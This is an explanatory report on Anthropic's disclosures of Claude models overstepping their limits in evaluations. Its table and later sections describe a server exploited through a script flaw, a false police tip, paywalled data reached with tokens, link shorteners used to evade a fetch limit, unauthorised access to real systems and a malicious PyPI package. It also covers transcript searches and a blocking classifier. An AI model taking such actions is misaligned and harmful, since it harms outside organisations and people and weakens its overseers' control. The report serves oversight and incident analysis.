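Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of overreach by its Claude models. Some involved the websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact, but outsiders cannot easily check this because it does not name the organisations.

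Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes the individual cases in more detail. The second and third columns below are inferences from those descriptions.

| What Claude did | Change left on the other system | Check that might have found it earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Ran commands on a university's server through a flaw in a script | Possibly copies of files | The university records which programs its web server starts |
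| Submitted real forms, including a false tip to the police | A stored submission | Anthropic flags any form sent to a live site |
| Used access tokens to reach data that normally requires a fee | Probably none | The site's owner looks for unusual direct queries |
| Used link-shortening services to get around a length limit on its fetch tool | A new short link | Anthropic flags those services' addresses in tool calls |

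Anthropic could not inspect the other organisations' systems, and staff there would have had trouble telling that an AI had submitted a form. For the forms and short links, a fixed check on Claude's outgoing requests would have been simpler than inspecting the environment.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page asked for information about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Claude submitted a tip written as if by someone who recalled seeing a person matching the description, although the page described no suspect. The police say that the tip was flagged as spam and never reached their crime centre. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* says the police were notified in the week of 9 October. The department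 called the delay unacceptable.

The tip Claude submitted changed the state of the police's system, but inspecting that system could at most have shown that the tip was false. Showing that an AI had written it required Anthropic's transcript of the run, which is probably also how the incident was discovered. Anthropic concluded from the transcript that Claude seemed to be producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms, so a judge that checked only for broken instructions might have cleared the run. Anthropic has since cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations.

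### An incident that the first search missed

A search of the logs can fail before any judge reads them if it leaves out the run containing the misuse. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, Anthropic searched the transcripts of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

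That search covered about 141,000 transcripts from runs that Anthropic believed could have had internet access. The search missed a set of runs that had also been online, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff found these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and they included a fourth incident, from January. A record of outside connections from every test environment would have listed these runs, whatever staff believed about their internet access.

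Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) for Claude to review. The search found all four known incidents and no others as severe. Even if the known incidents were typical, finding four out of four is compatible with a true recall as low as about 47%, at 95% confidence.

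Before these incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If a company reviews 5% of its runs, it has a 95% chance of missing an incident confined to one run. Anthropic has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags a tool call, it stops the call from running, ends the task and alerts a person. False alarms are more disruptive here because each one stops a harmless task, so blocking makes most sense for actions that would be hard to undo.

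In one of the July incidents, outside software detected the harm before Anthropic did. Claude had published a malicious package on PyPI, a public collection of Python software. Willison (2026), a software developer, notes that automated scanners got the package removed within about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 systems. Anthropic found the run only when it searched its transcripts in July. The scanners examined the package itself, so they didn't need Claude's log or any information about who published it.
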